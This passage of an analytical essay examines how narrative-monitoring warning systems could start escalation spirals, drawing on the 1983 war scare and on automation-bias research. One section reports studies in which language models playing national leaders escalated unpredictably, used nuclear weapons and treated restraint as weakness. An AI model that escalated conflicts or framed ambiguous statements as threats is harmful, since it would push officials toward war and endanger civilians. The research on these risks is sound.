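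Miles argues more convincingly that Soviet leaders did not consider striking first and that RYAN did not drive events that November. The clearest examples of the reporting cycle come from the following spring. But he accepts that some Soviet units took precautions, and the KGB's archives remain closed to most researchers. Officers in London were still sending home false evidence of an attack. Even if nobody in Moscow believed it at the time, someone might have in a worse crisis.

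### From one alarm to two alerts

A narrative monitor could start a similar cycle between two governments, even if neither plans to attack:

1. Country A's monitor flags a surge of hostile stories from country B.
2. A's government cancels military leave, moves aircraft to other bases and explains to the public that B has become more threatening.
3. B's monitor flags a surge in A's claims about B, while B's satellites detect the aircraft.
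4. B puts its own forces on alert and denounces A.
5. A's monitor registers a bigger surge than the first one, and A's analysts conclude that the original alarm was right.

The first surge could be a statistical accident, a reaction to the news or a decoy. Publishing the intelligence behind the alarm would add to the talk on both sides, as Western disclosures did in 2022.

In the last step, A's analysts mistakenly treat a reaction to their own alert as new evidence. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent and the first alarm multiplies the odds by 5, which raises the estimate to about 9 per cent. If they multiply the odds by 5 again after B's counter-alert, the estimate reaches about 34 per cent. But B would probably have gone on alert whether or not it planned to attack, because A had just done so, and the counter-alert should change the estimate very little.

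The size of each response determines whether the cycle dies out. If each side answers with an alert half as large as the one it sees, the total will never exceed twice the first alert. If each response is 20 per cent larger than the last, the tenth will be about six times as large as the first alert. Two governments that each want to appear slightly more determined than the other can therefore reach a dangerous level of alert through steps that each look moderate.

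People can stop this cycle at several points. An analyst may find that a speech or an election explains the surge. A minister may choose precautions that the other side cannot see. Perroots interrupted a possible cycle by declining to raise an alert in response to a Soviet one. Restraint also carries a risk, since his decision would have looked like a mistake if the Soviet Union had attacked.

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm to be false. Miles notes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion immediately, and takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack. The incident also shows the value of distrusting a new warning system, as this one was only about a year old.

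A narrative alarm allows more time for checking than a missile alarm, but it is harder to disprove. If a missile does not arrive within half an hour, the warning was wrong. A warning that a neighbour is preparing its public for war can go unresolved for months, while each new hostile article may seem to support it.

### Do people defer to a machine?

Putting a person between the monitor and the alert order helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this willingness in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After answering, some received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answers.

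People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to taking its advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has seen a few impressive demonstrations could therefore be more likely to rely too much on such a system than one who has never used it. Participants' reliance on advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their own confidence and how competent the researchers had said the adviser was.

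The experiment is closer to a monitor that only advises than simulations in which software makes the decisions are. But identifying an aircraft is a short task with a correct answer, and the participants were members of the public. A cabinet that receives a narrative alarm can ask for more evidence and argue about it for days. It also has far more to lose by being wrong, which could make officials more careful or less willing to ignore a warning.

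Automation bias is only one reason why people pass on a doubtful alarm. The KGB officers in London did not trust RYAN, but they complied with it because their superiors wanted reports. Training people to question software would not solve that problem.

### Language models in simulated crises

The first well-known test of language models in such crises is now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

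All five models escalated at times, even when no conflict had begun, and did so unpredictably. They tended to build up their arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. These models were much less capable than current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave today.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with similar teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams chose broadly similar overall approaches but differed on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths hardly changed the simulated teams' choices. A government therefore could not rely on such a simulation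 to learn how a cautious or reckless leader would respond to an alarm.

Newer models reason about their opponents in much more detail. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

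Claude wrote at one point that the two sides were in a spiral, and it de-escalated. At another, it wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak" under nuclear pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit, and it lost because its opponents learned that they could push it further. With a deadline, it escalated much more readily. If real decision-makers behave similarly, a warning that an attack is days away could be more dangerous than one that gives no date.

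These games cannot show how often an advisory monitor would lead to war or nuclear use in a real crisis, even though 20 of the 21 games included nuclear use. The models made the decisions themselves, nobody in the games could die, and a country that backed down could lose the match. A monitor only reports on an adversary's messages, and officials, who may reject the report, decide how to respond.

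The games do point to a risk in model-written summaries. A model that treats restraint as weakness when it plays a national leader may also describe an adversary's ambiguous statement as a test of resolve. An official could then read an argument for escalation in what looks like a neutral report. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same messages, some from real build-ups and some from crises that passed, and comparing how threatening the summaries sound.

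In a further test, people would again make the decisions. Teams of officials could play the same crisis, each randomly assigned no monitor, an accurate monitor or one that raises a false alarm. If the teams with the false alarm put their forces on alert more often and kept them there after contrary evidence arrived, the monitor would be adding to the danger. A game between two teams, each with its own monitor, would show whether their alerts trigger each other.

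### Warning that buys time

The best reply to these fears is that having no warning system can be more dangerous than having one. A government that expects no notice of an attack may feel that it has to strike first or keep its forces ready to fire, when a warning system it trusted would let it wait.

The Advisory Board estimated that Soviet radars had once given about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites extended this to about 30 minutes by 1983. The Soviets then calculated that the American Pershing II missiles, soon to arrive in West Germany, could reach Moscow with only about 8 minutes' warning. That was less than the roughly ten minutes that Soviet leaders might have had to confer, agree and issue orders, so they had strong reason to worry about a surprise attack.

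Good intelligence also seems to have calmed the Warsaw Pact during Able Archer. Miles reports that Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. These sources could reassure Moscow because an attack would probably have changed what the officers heard and what the spy saw.

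Narrative monitoring is less able to provide such reassurance. It can show that a hostile story began in a newspaper or as a reaction to a speech, which may stop officials from mistaking it for an organised campaign. But the absence of a surge in hostile stories is only weak evidence that no attack is coming, as Israel learned in 1973. An early alarm from narrative monitoring is most useful when governments use the extra days to look for better evidence.

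### Keeping an alarm from becoming an order

The cost rule needs another term to take account of provocation. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C + r × W

where p, L and C are the chance of an attack, the loss avoided and the cost of acting, as before. The new terms are r, the extra chance of war that the step itself creates, and W, the cost of that war. If the step deters the adversary, r is negative and the case for acting becomes stronger.

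With the invented figures used earlier, dispersing aircraft costs $20 million and avoids a $1 billion loss if the attack comes. At a 2.6 per cent chance of attack, the expected saving is $26 million, which is more than the cost. But if the other side can see the aircraft move, and this adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 billion war, moving them also adds $100 million in expected harm. The aircraft should then stay where they are unless other evidence raises the risk of attack. At a 64 per cent chance, the expected saving is $640 million, which justifies dispersal even with the added danger.

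Ordering extra satellite images creates almost no such danger, because it can be done without the adversary noticing. This is a good reason to separate alarms from alert orders. A monitor's alarm could automatically bring in more analysts and start a search for other evidence, while any visible military step would require a separate decision based on more than messages. This separation is especially useful when the monitor has low precision, and it would rule out the kind of automatic counter-messaging Theiss recommends.

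The separation causes delay, which matters if an attack is coming. A government can reduce the delay by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify each step and who can order it. It also needs a rule for standing forces down, or a precaution may continue because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

Analysts can make the loop less likely by recording what their own side has been doing. The Advisory Board found that American officials had been unable to match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. A monitoring team needs a calendar of its own country's exercises, speeches and alerts next to the graph of hostile stories. It also has to record the original source of every report, so that it doesn't count five reports of the same BBC broadcast as five warnings.

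The board's main recommendation was that analysts of an episode like the war scare should set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it is, and judge how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it, rather than being forced into a single conclusion. Suppose analysts in 1984 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Soviet fear was real and an 80 per cent chance that it was for show. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do ten times as much harm as wrongly believing in false fear, the weighted risk of dismissing the fear is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the weighted risk of believing in it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. It would make sense to avoid provocative exercises, even though the fear was probably for show.

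This method is dangerous if analysts consider only one kind of catastrophe. Soviet planners could have used the same arithmetic to argue that even a small chance of an American first strike justified drastic action. Analysts therefore have to include fear among the possible explanations for an adversary's behavior, and a war started by mistake among the possible harms.

Governments can also avoid sending alarming signals. According to Miles, American officials kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Announcing exercises in advance serves the same purpose, although an attacker can abuse the practice, as Egypt did with its regular manoeuvres in 1973.

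When analysts cannot tell whether an adversary is afraid or preparing to attack, officials can ask its government. A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in a diary entry quoted by Jones and colleagues that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that Washington should assure them nobody was planning one. He and his secretary of state had just discussed setting up new channels to Moscow. Talking cannot prove that a government is sincere, since a government planning a surprise attack will also offer reassurance. But officials can use a channel to explain an exercise or correct a false report before the other side responds, and they need to have it working before a warning comes.
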